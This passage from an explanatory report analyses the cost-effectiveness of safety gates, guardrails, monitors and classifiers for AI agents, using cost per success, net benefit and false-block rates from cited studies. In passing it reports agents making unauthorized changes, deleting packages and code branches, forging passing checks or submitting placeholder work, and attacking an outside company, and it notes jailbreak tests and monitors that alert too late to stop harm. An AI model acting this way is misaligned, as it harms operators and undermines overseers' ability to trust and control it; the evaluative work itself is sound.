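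That figure is uncertain because the 95% interval for the gain in success rate runs from 5.6 to 20.6 percentage points, which alone puts the cost of an added success between about CNY 5 and CNY 20. The arms with the layer also had longer time limits and extra planning rules, so the incremental ratio reflects all three changes, not just the layer.

An incremental ratio is a rate, which is easy to forget when it is large. *Real-World Cost-Effectiveness Analysis* gives the hypothetical case of a treatment with a ratio of roughly $348,000 per year of life, even though it costs only $7,980 more per patient and adds about eight days of life.

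### When the incremental ratio is negative or undefined

Liu and colleagues tested a fifth arm, which used a stepwise mode already present in the RATs software. It cost CNY 3.24 per run and succeeded in 25.6% of runs, so it was more expensive and less successful than plain RATs. Its incremental ratio is about −12.5. The refined skills, which were cheaper and more successful, have a ratio of about −1.3. Because both ratios are negative, the sign can't be used to tell which change was an improvement.

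Health economists know this problem well. *Cost-effectiveness of chronic fatigue self-management versus usual care*, a clinical trial, plots extra cost against extra effect on a plane with four quadrants and notes that a negative ratio leaves it unclear which treatment is better. The size of a negative ratio does not resolve this. A gate that saves $10 and adds six successes has a ratio of −$1.67, and so does a gate that costs $10 more and loses six successes.

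The ratio is also unreliable when the two arms have nearly the same number of successes. *A Markov computer simulation model of the economics of neuromuscular blockade*, a study of intensive-care drugs, points out that equal effectiveness means dividing by zero. The checker that Sah and colleagues tested came close to this. On airline tasks with GPT-OSS-20B, it used about 57,600 more tokens per run and the agent passed one more run out of 150, which works out to about 8.6 million tokens per added pass. If the agent had instead passed one run fewer than the comparison arm, the ratio would have been about minus 8.6 million.

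The usual repair is to put a value on the outcome and subtract. *Aligning opportunity cost and net benefit criteria* gives the formula:

incremental net benefit = value of one outcome × extra outcomes − extra cost

If the result is positive, the measure is worth its cost. When a robot success is worth CNY 10, the refined skills gain CNY 4.03 per run and the stepwise mode loses CNY 3.12. Adding or removing one success changes the total only by the value of that success, so the total never becomes infinite. *Cost-Effectiveness of a Home Based Intervention for Secondary Prevention of Readmission*, a study of heart patients, recommends this calculation whenever the ratio is negative or the 95% interval for either cost or effect includes zero. Many experiments with safety measures for agents would meet that condition.

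### Cheap measures that achieve little

Suppose a simple filter catches one of the invented agent's 20 forbidden attempts, and the agent recovers from the block for five cents without losing the task. The filter then costs five cents per violation prevented, compared with 50 cents for the full gate. But if preventing a violation is worth $3, the filter's net benefit is $2.95, while the gate's is $20 after subtracting its $10 cost and $5 for each of the six passes it loses.

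A small measure can have the best ratio because it deals only with the easiest cases. To avoid choosing it by mistake, an evaluator can plot cost against success for every option and discard any that another option beats on both. The remaining options form the cost–success frontier, also called the Pareto frontier.

Kassianik and colleagues' results on offensive security challenges illustrate this. The table lists selected models, with costs recalculated from the total bills. DeepSeek v4 Flash appears twice, under two spending caps. The other models had a cap of $2.10 per run.

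| Model | Cost per run | Success rate | Cost per success | Beaten on both by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $0.01 | 9.4% | $0.14 | none |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash, $0.80 cap | $0.26 | 76.1% | $0.34 | none |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $0.31 | 65.8% | $0.48 | DeepSeek v4 Flash, $0.80 cap |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.35 | 79.5% | $0.44 | none |
| GPT-5.5 | $0.36 | 94.1% | $0.39 | none |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash, $2.10 cap | $0.42 | 86.4% | $0.48 | GPT-5.5 |
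| Claude Opus 4.8 | $0.81 | 76.2% | $1.06 | GPT-5.5 |

Kassianik and colleagues' own figures per solve are three times as high, at $0.42 for Sol and $1.16 for GPT-5.5. The researchers appear to divide the bill for all three attempts at each challenge by the average number of challenges solved in one round of attempts. (Their bill for DeepSeek v4 Pro is $64.58, but with a cap of $0.75 per attempt, trying each of the 39 challenges once could have cost at most about $29.) The factor of three is the same for every model in the table, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

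Sol has the best ratio only because its refusals are cheap. GPT-5.5 is the obvious choice for someone who needs the challenges solved, such as a hired security tester. It costs ten cents more per run than DeepSeek v4 Flash under the lower cap, or about 57 cents for each additional success.

An operator can beat some options on the frontier by splitting the challenges between two others. Luna is on the frontier, but sending 19% of the challenges to GPT-5.5 and the rest to the capped DeepSeek model would match Luna's success rate for about 28 cents per run instead of 35.

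A frontier also depends on test conditions. After the evaluators' account passed an OpenAI verification check, Sol's success rate was 87.2%. Kassianik and colleagues caution that other things may have changed between the runs before and after verification. Still, Sol's position in the table isn't a reliable guide for a user with a verified account.

### Success at each budget

Each cap gives a different point on the plot, and joining a model's points gives a curve of success against budget. Kassianik and colleagues drew these curves from completed runs, as Moalla and colleagues did for *h1*. The agents had no information about their budgets, so a smaller budget would not have changed how they worked.

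The slope of the curve shows how much additional spending would raise the success rate. On the offensive challenges, letting Claude Opus 4.8 spend beyond $0.80 raised its success rate by 18.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 10.3 to 29.1. GPT-5.5 gained only 2.6 points, because it had usually succeeded before spending that much. For DeepSeek v4 Flash, the higher cap added successes at about $1.53 each. This raised its average cost per success from 34 to 48 cents, so the lower cap ranks higher on cost per success, even for a user who values a solved challenge at $100.

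On the defensive tasks, in which agents investigated recorded security incidents, a larger budget often improved scores very little. Doubling DeepSeek v4 Flash's cap from $2.10 to $4.20 changed its score from 73.0% to 73.9%, a difference well within the noise. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 91.3% within $0.80 per question and 93.9% with its full budget. Kassianik and colleagues think the extra money often paid for more searches after the agent had already missed the important evidence.

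When a job has a minimum standard, an evaluator can set it before looking at costs. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) does this for agents that diagnose failures in computer systems. It counts an agent as usable only if it beats the best method without a language model, which found the cause in 38.9% of cases. Setting the standard before seeing the results keeps evaluators from choosing one that a favored agent just passes.

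Three of the usable set-ups diagnosed 68.9%, 85.6% and 88.9% of cases correctly, at about 1, 5 and 26 cents per case. The cheapest has by far the lowest cost per success. Moving from the second set-up to the third costs over $6 for each additional correct diagnosis, although the third averages only 29 cents per correct diagnosis. That $6 is very little for a company that loses thousands of dollars an hour during an outage.

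A frontier doesn't determine which of its points a user should choose. Zellinger and Thomson (2025) make this objection in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* and propose a "price of error", the most a user would pay to avoid one mistake. With that price, a user can compare a cheap, error-prone model and an expensive, accurate one on the same scale.

### Counting the harm in failed runs

A failed run affects cost per success only through the money spent on it, whether the agent gave up or deleted a database. Counting only safe successes doesn't fix this, because harmless and harmful failures both count as zero. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 office tasks and found unauthorized changes in 15.2% of runs. In 11.4% of runs, the agent made unauthorized changes but also reached its goal, so a count of safe successes would exclude them. In the other 3.8%, the agent failed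 the task, so the unauthorized changes wouldn't affect the count.

Net benefit can charge for harm wherever it occurs. If a pass is worth *V* dollars and a violation does *H* dollars of harm,

net benefit = *V* × passes − total cost − *H* × violations

In the invented example, suppose a pass is worth $5. With the gate, there are 54 passes, no violations and a bill of $110, so the net benefit is 54 × $5 − $110 = $160. Without the gate, there are 60 passes and a bill of $100, so the net benefit is 60 × $5 − $100 = $200 before subtracting harm. Until harm is counted, the gate is therefore $40 worse, with $30 of that from the six lost passes and $10 from the larger bill.

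Without the gate, 12 of the 60 passes broke a rule. If only those 12 violations do harm, the gate is better when 12 × *H* is more than $40, which means each violation costs more than $3.33. That assumption would hold if, for example, the harm comes from an improper refund that goes through only when the task succeeds.

But the agent also took the forbidden action in eight runs that failed. If those violations did as much harm as the others, there are 20 to count, and the threshold falls to $40 ÷ 20 = $2 per violation. Leaving out the failed runs would make the gate look worthwhile only if each violation were priced much higher.

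*WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026) provides real data for the same calculation. It tested 24 models on 690 office tasks with simulated email, calendars and customer records. A task counts as complete only if the records end up exactly as they should, so any run with a harmful side effect, such as an email to the wrong person, counts as failed. The last three columns of the table show net benefit per task if a completed task is worth $1.

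| Model | Completed | Harmful | Cost per task | Cost per success | Harm costs $0 | Harm costs $10 | Harm costs $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 70.7% | 21.4% | $0.003 | $0.004 | $0.70 | −$1.44 | −$20.70 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 88.0% | 6.8% | $0.022 | $0.025 | $0.86 | $0.18 | −$5.94 |
| Gemini-3.1-pro | 95.5% | 2.9% | $0.076 | $0.080 | $0.88 | $0.59 | −$2.02 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.2% | 2.5% | $0.182 | $0.189 | $0.78 | $0.53 | −$1.72 |
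| Claude Fable 5 | 97.7% | 1.9% | $0.355 | $0.363 | $0.62 | $0.43 | −$1.28 |

Claude Fable 5 costs about 86 times as much per success as Qwen3.5, but Qwen3.5 does harm in more than a fifth of tasks. If each harmful action costs more than about $3.30, using Qwen3.5 is worse than leaving the tasks undone.

Of these five models, Gemini-3.1-pro is the best choice until harm reaches about $25, and Fable 5 is best above about $26. When harm is $100, all five have a negative net benefit, so an operator would do better to use none of them. Cost per success can't show that using none is better, because some model always has the lowest ratio.

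The $25 threshold is uncertain because it depends on the difference between 2.9% and 1.9% of tasks having harmful side effects, or about seven tasks out of 690. Styles and Miller also estimated costs from text length, assuming no caching, and advise using the estimates to rank models rather than to predict a bill. The collapse of Qwen3.5's advantage doesn't depend on such small differences.

A single value for *H* also treats all harm alike. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports a safety audit that flagged 65 unsafe actions by agents, 75% of them irreversible. In one run, an agent deleted the software packages it was working with. Another advantage of net benefit over a ratio is that an evaluator can price each type of harm separately and add up the charges.

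### Costs that fall on other people

A price put on harm can leave out people who are harmed. Zellinger and Thomson estimate the price of a wrong medical diagnosis from lawsuits. They multiply a $500,000 payout by a chance of about one in 1,500 that an error leads to a suit, which gives $333, though earlier in the same passage they put the price at about $1,000. The $333 is roughly what an error costs a doctor or an insurer, and it excludes the harm to patients who never sue.

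Delay is another cost that often falls on somebody else. The invented gate adds 300 minutes of waiting over 100 runs. If a minute of waiting costs ten cents, the delay adds $30 to the gate's disadvantage and raises the harm threshold from $2 to $3.50. If people sit idle while they wait, at $1 per minute, the threshold becomes $17. Zellinger and Thomson's formula includes prices for delay and for tasks the system declines, so it can handle a gate that makes people wait or refuses work.

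Erol and colleagues likewise allow an evaluator to add other items to the cost of an attempt, such as queueing time or a share of the hardware. Few evaluations include such items. Kassianik and colleagues state that they leave out servers and human analysts' time. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a survey of agent efficiency, lists human labor and transfers of cost between parties among the field's open problems.

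The ratio can also leave out set-up costs. The refined skills in *RegHarness* reduce both cost per run and cost per success, but neither figure includes the cost of developing them. The coding agent that developed them on these tasks read an estimated 9.9 billion tokens, over 97% of them cached, and wrote at least 33.6 million. That would cost roughly $4,300 at the Claude Sonnet prices used earlier, and the agent was a Claude Opus model, which normally costs more. The refined skills save about seven cents per run, so it would take about 60,000 runs to recover $4,300 from that saving alone. The additional successes could make up the cost much sooner if they are worth more than a few cents each.

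### Prices that change

The tie between CNY 3.83 and 3.85 also depends on one provider's price list. The checking layer reads about ten times as many tokens as plain RATs, but the provider served 89.5% of them from its cache at a 98% discount. Other providers charge a tenth of the full price for cached tokens, and some set-ups can't use a cache. The table shows costs recalculated from Liu and colleagues' token counts for the arms with the original skills.

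| Price per million cached tokens | Cost per success, no layer | Cost per success, with layer | Cost of each added success |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNY 0.02 (actual) | CNY 3.83 | CNY 3.85 | CNY 3.90 |
| CNY 0.10 (a tenth of full price) | CNY 3.86 | CNY 4.56 | CNY 6.00 |
| CNY 1.00 (no discount) | CNY 4.15 | CNY 12.50 | CNY 30 |

With no discount, the layer triples the cost per success although the robot does exactly the same things.

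Recalculating a bill from token counts also requires each model's price per token. In *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged* (2026), a large model cost between $0.035 and $0.041 per task. At the small model's price, the same work would have cost less than one cent.

Net benefit is sometimes less sensitive to prices than the ratio is. If token prices fell to a tenth, so would the whole invented bill, and the gate's extra cost would drop from $10 to $1. The harm threshold would fall only from $2 to $1.55, because most of the gate's disadvantage comes from the six lost passes.

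### Dropping hard tasks and stopping early

A team that has to report its cost per success can lower the figure without improving its work, for example by dropping hard tasks. In the earlier example, where runs cost $1 each and succeed on 90% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones, dropping the hard tasks cuts the cost per success from $2.00 to $1.11.

If the team has five tasks of each kind and a success is worth $20, dropping the hard tasks lowers the net benefit from $90 to $85, so it is a mistake. Dropping them would be sensible only if a success were worth less than $10. The ratio improves by 44% in either case.

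Stopping runs early, at a set cap, has a similar effect because it cuts off expensive failures along with some runs that would have succeeded. In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface*, a failed run cost 4.7 to 22.9 times as much as a completed run in set-ups without a client for MCP, a standard way of connecting tools. Cost per success is lowest at the cap where one more success would cost as much as the current average, but net benefit is highest where one more success would cost as much as it is worth, which may be at a much higher cap.

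An evaluator can make these choices visible by fixing the task list in advance, counting every task on it, and adding a cost for each unfinished task, such as the price of having a person do it. That cost should also apply when an agent refuses or a gate ends the run.

Agents can also distort the ratio by faking success. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* describes agents that submitted placeholder work or forged a passing check, mostly on open-ended tasks without an automatic test. A forged success costs little, so it lowers the ratio. It also raises net benefit, so changing the measure doesn't help unless somebody checks the results.

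### The case for keeping the ratio

An auditor can check cost per success from a bill and a list of outcomes, without deciding what a deleted database is worth. Net benefit depends on *V* and *H*, which somebody has to choose. A company selling the invented gate could set *H* at $100 and announce a gain of $1,960, while an opponent could set it at $1 and report a loss of $20.

Putting a price on harm can also lead people to overlook harm that has no price. The Center for Effective Government, an advocacy group, gives an example in *OMB Finalizes Changes to Regulatory Decision-Making*. In 2001 the US Environmental Protection Agency proposed a rule on cooling systems that kill fish. The agency couldn't put a money value on all the benefits, but argued that they justified a fairly protective standard. The White House office that reviews regulations made the agency adopt a weaker option with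 higher calculated net benefits. The Center says this in effect ignored the unpriced benefits.

Ranking by ratio is sometimes the right method. Detsky and Naglie explain in *A Clinician's Guide to Cost-Effectiveness Analysis* that a health service with limited money can get the most health from its budget by ranking programs by their incremental ratios. The same would work for an operator with $30 to spend on separate systems. Suppose three measures would prevent 20 violations for $10, 30 for $20 and 33 for $30. Buying the two with the best ratios prevents 50 violations, while spending everything on the third prevents 33. This works because the operator can buy the measures separately and the violations are equally bad. It doesn't work for choosing between a weak gate and a strong one in front of the same agent, because the operator can buy only one of them.

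Economists who assess regulations still advise caution about these ratios. *Advice on Guidance* (Blomquist, 2025) reviews a draft revision of American federal guidance. It agrees with the draft that benefit–cost ratios are not meaningful indicators of net benefits and that cost-effectiveness ratios should be used carefully.

The objection about choosing *H* has a good answer, which is not to choose it. An evaluator can report the value at which the decision changes and let readers decide which side of it they are on. For the invented gate, the threshold also depends on the value of a pass:

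| Value of a pass | Gate is better if a violation costs more than | The same, if only the 12 violations in completed runs do harm |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | $0.80 | $1.33 |
| $5 | $2.00 | $3.33 |
| $20 | $6.50 | $10.83 |
| $100 | $30.50 | $50.83 |

A manager may not know whether an unauthorized change to a customer's account costs $50 or $5,000. If a pass is worth $5, the difference doesn't matter, because both figures are far above the threshold. Zellinger and Thomson find that the best model often stays the same over a wide range of prices, so a rough estimate of the harm may be enough.

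Health economists use the same approach. According to *Economic evaluation of disease elimination*, the World Health Organization has called for results to be reported at a range of monetary values for a unit of health. The intensive-care study tested every value from zero to $100,000 for a year of life in full health.

A range can show statistical uncertainty too. *A Tutorial on Net Benefit Regression for Real-World Cost-Effectiveness Analysis* describes the acceptability curve, which gives the probability that a treatment is worth its cost at each possible value of the outcome. For the invented gate, the value to vary is the harm from a violation. With a pass worth $5 and all 20 violations counted, the probability that the gate is better is less than 5% if a violation costs $1, about 50% at $2, about 95% at $3 and over 99% at $5. (This treats the 100 tasks as a sample from a larger workload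 and assumes that the six affected tasks the agent passes with the gate are among the 12 it passes without it.)

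## From test results to deployment, where violations are rare

The hypothetical gate prevents 20 violations for $10 because the agent attempts a violation in 20 of its 100 tasks. Tests often have rates this high because evaluators learn little about a gate from runs where it has nothing to stop. For example, Sigdel and Baral altered 20% of the eligible tool calls in their recordings to make them unsafe or invalid. In ordinary use, an agent may attempt a violation only once in thousands of runs, but the operator still pays for the gate in every run.

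### Cost per violation prevented

A gate costs money in runs without a violation, through inspection and false blocks. Dividing that cost by the number of violations it prevents per run gives

cost per violation prevented = (inspection cost + false-block rate × cost of a false block) ÷ (violation rate × share caught)

The false-block rate here is the average number of false blocks per run. The formula leaves out the cost of correct blocks, which is 50 cents per violation prevented in the invented example. If the blocks are similar, that amount stays the same however rare violations are, so it can carry over from a test to deployment, unlike the rest of the cost per violation prevented.

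The table shows the result for a checker that costs two cents a run and catches every violation. The last two columns also assume that 1% of runs have a false block, which costs 50 cents.

| Runs with a violation | Inspection cost per violation prevented | Added by false blocks | False blocks per violation prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $0.10 | $0.025 | 0.05 |
| 1% | $2 | $0.50 | 1 |
| 0.1% | $20 | $5 | 10 |
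| 0.01% (one in 10,000) | $200 | $50 | 100 |

The checker costs 12.5 cents per violation prevented in the test and $250 in the last row, although it works equally well in both. If it caught only half the violations, both costs would double.

Operators rarely know the violation rate precisely. By the rule of three, 300 ordinary runs without a violation show only that the rate is probably below 1%. The cost per violation prevented is then at least $2.50, with no upper limit. After 30,000 runs without a violation, the lower limit would be $250.

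### Measuring false blocks on ordinary work

A false-block rate from a test can be just as misleading. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) describes a detector for harmful instructions planted in an agent's stored memory. The detector's original false-positive rate came from sessions that contained planted instructions but leaked no data. In a later test on 4,160 harmless sessions with 13 models, it flagged 41.2% of them, because it flags any session in which the agent looks something up in its memory before sending a message, which is normal for an agent.

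Small samples of harmless work are a problem too. *Parallax* (2026) reports that a gate with several layers of checks blocked none of 50 legitimate actions in its default configuration, but the true rate of false blocks could still be as high as about 6%. If each run has one checked action and one run in 10,000 has a violation, false blocks at that rate would add $300 to the cost of each violation prevented.

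In its strictest configuration, the same gate blocked 18 of the 50 actions. Fourteen of those blocks came from a classifier trained to recognise malicious text, which mistook ordinary file operations, emails and web requests for attacks. The default configuration sends such actions to a language model instead. A false-block rate measured in one configuration may therefore be useless for predicting the rate in another.

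*Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) uses a larger sample of 312 clean actions, on which any refusal is an error. The paper warns that the rate of these errors isn't the total interruption rate of a product. Its checks cost about $944 for 1.43 million calls to various models, or less than a tenth of a cent each. But 50 checks per run would cost 3.3 cents, or $330 per violation prevented if one run in 10,000 contains a violation.

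Anthropic measured a 0.4% false-block rate for auto mode on real work. At that rate, a run with 50 checked calls has 0.2 false blocks on average. If each false block costs five cents, they add one cent to the cost of the average run. If one run in 10,000 has a violation and 83% of violations are caught, false blocks add about $120 to the cost of each violation prevented.

### Guards on database writes

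The number of false blocks a guard makes can depend on what else is happening around the agent. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) studies guards that check a database write just before it takes effect, because the record may have changed since the agent read it. Suppose an agent is about to release a data set that passed validation. The release is unsafe if the data set has since failed validation, but still fine if somebody has only updated its audit record.

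The study compared three guards. The strictest blocks a write if anything in the system has changed, the second blocks it if the record in question has changed, and the third blocks it only if the conditions for a safe write no longer hold. Each guard faced 3,520 scripted writes, of which 1,600 would have been unsafe and another 1,600 followed a harmless change or coincided with one. All three stopped every unsafe write. The strictest guard also blocked all 1,600 of the harmless cases, the second blocked 80% of them, and the third blocked none. The median check took less than 0.2 milliseconds with any of the guards, so checking adds almost no delay and the choice of guard depends on false blocks and missed violations.

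In a second experiment, Zheng and colleagues had other programs change records while the agents were working, and varied the share of changes that were harmless. When 10% of the changes were harmless, 66.0% of writes were unsafe without a guard. A guard that checked whether the record had changed wrongly blocked 4.8% of writes, or about seven for every 100 violations prevented. When half of the changes were harmless, 38.5% of writes were unsafe without the guard, and the guard wrongly blocked 29.2%, or 76 for every 100 violations prevented. When 70% were harmless, it wrongly blocked 45.5% of all attempted writes.

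The researchers chose these mixtures, so none of the rates predicts what a particular company would see. An operator could get a better estimate by checking database logs for how often a record changes while an agent is using it, and how often the change matters.

The third guard also depends on a complete list of conditions to avoid false blocks. It missed all five kinds of hazard that weren't on its list, such as deleting a file that another job had just started to use. The other two guards caught three of the five.

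### Guardrails for household robots

*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares six guardrails, some in several versions, for agents that act in a simulated home. The tests used 300 safe tasks and 300 harmful ones. The table shows selected results on the safe tasks.

| Guardrail | Safe tasks wrongly stopped | Safe tasks completed | Total time, relative to no guardrail |
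|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 64.8% | 1.00 |
| AgentSpec, fixed rules | 3.4% | 63.8% | 1.03 |
| RoboSafe, a language model reasons about every action | 91.0% | 11.3% | 4.45 |

The lowest false-positive rate was 1.67%, for a version of Llama Guard that reads the instruction and an image of the room before the agent makes a plan. Total time ranged from 0.96 to 4.45 times that without a guardrail. The total can be lower with a guardrail because tasks that it stops end early, so Wang and colleagues also timed the guardrails separately. AgentSpec's checks took almost no time, while RoboSafe's took 22.8 seconds per task.

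RoboSafe prevented the most harm. Without a guardrail, 47.7% of harmful instructions written to get past the agent's own safeguards led to harm. The rate was 5.8% with RoboSafe and 20.1% with a text-only version of Llama Guard, which wrongly stopped 2.7% of safe tasks.

If harmful and harmless instructions were equally common, choosing RoboSafe over this version of Llama Guard would cause about six extra false blocks for each additional harm prevented. That could be a sensible trade if the harm is a house fire. If only one instruction in 10,000 were harmful, preventing each additional harm would result in about 62,000 extra false blocks. So the guardrail that does best on a test with many harmful instructions may be a poor choice for a household that rarely gives them.

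### Approvals and lost time

The burden of a false block depends on who has to deal with it. Sigdel and Baral propose measuring approvals per task and the time until a task succeeds, including delays from blocks and approvals. Their strictest gate denied 6.7% of harmless calls and required 0.022 approvals per task, or one request in 45 runs. They simulated the approvals, so they didn't measure how long a real person would take.

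95th-percentile latency fell from 14.65 milliseconds without a gate to 7.04 with the strictest one. The gate refused calls early and limited retries, so the shorter times don't mean that more work got done.

*ADR* (2026) describes a company that monitors its agents and sends suspicious sessions to analysts. The analysts judged 34% of the alerts to be genuine problems, most often exposed passwords or other credentials. Another 17% were real but harmless, mainly tests by the company's own security staff, and 49% were false alarms. If each review costs $2, as in the earlier example of a two-minute approval, the company pays about $5.90 in reviews for each genuine problem it finds. This calculation doesn't require a separate estimate of the violation rate, because the alerts come from ordinary work. But the $5.90 doesn't include the cost of screening sessions that produced no alert, and it doesn't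 measure how many problems the system missed.

Frequent false alarms can also make reviewers less careful. *ScopeJudge* (2026), which tests checks on security-testing agents, calls this approval fatigue. It recommends two settings, one that catches many violations at low cost and one that catches as many as possible before false alarms become too common. An operator choosing the second should consider that a tired reviewer may approve a real violation, which would lower the share caught.

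### What developers' classifiers cost

AI developers also run classifiers over their models' traffic to stop dangerous requests and monitor agents. Their published figures for the extra compute this takes are useful estimates of inspection cost, but they aren't all measured against the same baseline.

| Safeguard | Compute | Effect on harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first-generation classifiers (2025) | 23.7% extra | Refusals up 0.38 percentage points |
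| Anthropic, next generation (2026) | About 1% extra | 0.05% refused |
| OpenAI, safety reasoning in some launches | Up to 16% of total | |
| OpenAI, monitoring of agents (August 2026) | About 20% of the compute monitored | |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the figures for both generations of its classifiers. Its earlier paper, *Constitutional Classifiers*, reports that the increase in refusals with the first generation wasn't statistically significant. For the next generation, the 1% estimate is for traffic on Claude Opus 4.0, while the 0.05% comes from a month of traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

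*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes that month as a shadow deployment. This normally means that the system logs its decisions without acting on them, as in trigger analysis, so the 0.05% is probably the share of traffic that it would have refused.

Most of the saving in compute came from running compute-heavy classifiers less often. In an intermediate version, a small classifier checked all traffic and passed about 10% of it to a larger one. The small classifier used a third as much compute per exchange, so checking 100 exchanges took as much compute as about 43 checks by the larger classifier alone. Cunningham and colleagues then replaced the first stage with a probe, a simple calculation on the internal signals the model already produces as it writes, and added a probe to the second stage. Together, these changes cut compute to about an eighth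 of the intermediate version's.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* says that safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total compute in some recent launches, which is equivalent to adding 19% to the compute used for everything else. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives a similar figure for monitoring, roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, with large differences between workloads. In September 2026, OpenAI said it had also added monitoring to all tool-using work in the public deployment of GPT-6 Astra, at "significant compute cost".

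If each run costs $1, one run in 10,000 contains a violation, and the monitor leads to every violation being stopped, a 20% overhead costs $2,000 per violation prevented and a 1% overhead costs $100. Anthropic's false refusals would add only $2.50 if each cost 50 cents and the 0.05% applied to runs. These amounts don't show which company has the better system, because Anthropic's classifiers check for dangerous content, such as help with chemical weapons, while OpenAI's monitoring checks for unauthorised behaviour by agents.

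A monitor can also raise an alert too late. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after its system detects concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. An agent can delete a database much faster than that, so a monitor may detect a much larger share of violations than it helps prevent.

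The compute figure also excludes the cost of changing how people work. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI tightened the isolation of its research systems and paused some training for two weeks. It says the new security requirements brought "great cost and delays" but doesn't give an amount.

### When a high cost per violation is worth paying

Paying $250 to prevent a violation is worthwhile if the violation would destroy data worth $50,000, but not if it would do $50 of harm. Anthropic's internal log of incidents in which its agents went too far includes one where an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of a shared code repository. In another, which could cost far more, an agent tried to change the structure of a production database.

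An operator who can estimate the harm can calculate how rare a violation would have to be before the gate stopped paying for itself:

break-even violation rate = (inspection cost + false-block rate × cost of a false block) ÷ (share caught × harm per violation)

The perfect checker in the first table costs $0.025 per run, including false blocks. If a violation does $50,000 of harm, the break-even rate is $0.025 ÷ $50,000, or one violation in two million runs. If a correct block has its own cost, the divisor is the harm minus that cost. The operator doesn't need to know whether the true rate is one in 10,000 or one in 100,000, since the checker is worth using in both cases. Net benefit gives the same answer, because it is zero at the break-even rate. A small company that couldn't survive the loss might reasonably pay more than the average harm would justify, as people do when they buy insurance.

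An average cost per violation prevented can still hide checks that cost more than the harm they prevent. Suppose there is one violation per 10,000 runs, and the 5% of runs with access to production systems contain 90% of the violations. Checking only those runs costs about $14 per violation prevented. Extending the same checks to all other runs costs about $2,400 for each additional violation prevented, because violations are much rarer in those runs. The extra checks may be worth paying for if a violation causes $50,000 of harm, but not if it causes $1,000.

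The same monitoring looks less cost-effective when a model misbehaves less often. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. If actual violations also fell by half, the same monitor would cost twice as much per violation prevented. But a more capable model can do more harm when it misbehaves. If the average harm per violation also doubled, the monitoring would be worth as much as before.

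### Research and training programmes

It's even harder to connect spending on safety research, or on training researchers, to violations prevented. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, compared programmes that bring people into the field by the number of quality-adjusted research years they produce. This measure adjusts each year of research for factors such as the researcher's ability and the topic's relevance. It counts only the difference between the research people do after the programme and what they would have done without it.

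Suppose a $100,000 course has 20 students. Four become safety researchers, and two of them would have done so anyway. If the other two each work for ten years, and a year of their work is worth half a standard research year, the course has produced ten quality-adjusted years at $10,000 each. If three of the four would have become researchers anyway, the cost rises to $20,000 per quality-adjusted year. Nobody can observe what the students would have done without the course. A programme with more good applicants than places could get a much better estimate by choosing among them by lottery and comparing the later careers of those it admitted and those it didn't.

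Even an accurate count of research years does not measure harm avoided. Research reduces harm only if it produces a method that works, a developer adopts the method, and the method prevents violations that existing safeguards would have missed. If a research year costs $10,000 and one year in 50 leads to a method that a developer adopts, each adopted method costs $500,000. The cost per violation prevented is then $500 if the method prevents 1,000 violations and $50,000 if it prevents ten. A funder may have no good way to tell which figure is closer to the truth.

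The measure is more useful for comparing two courses that lead to similar research, because the uncertain later steps are roughly the same for both. It doesn't measure whether the research succeeded. *Constitutional Classifiers++* has 29 authors, and their time would count as the same number of research years whether the classifiers' overhead fell to 1% or stayed at 23.7%, a difference of about $227,000 per million runs at $1 per run.
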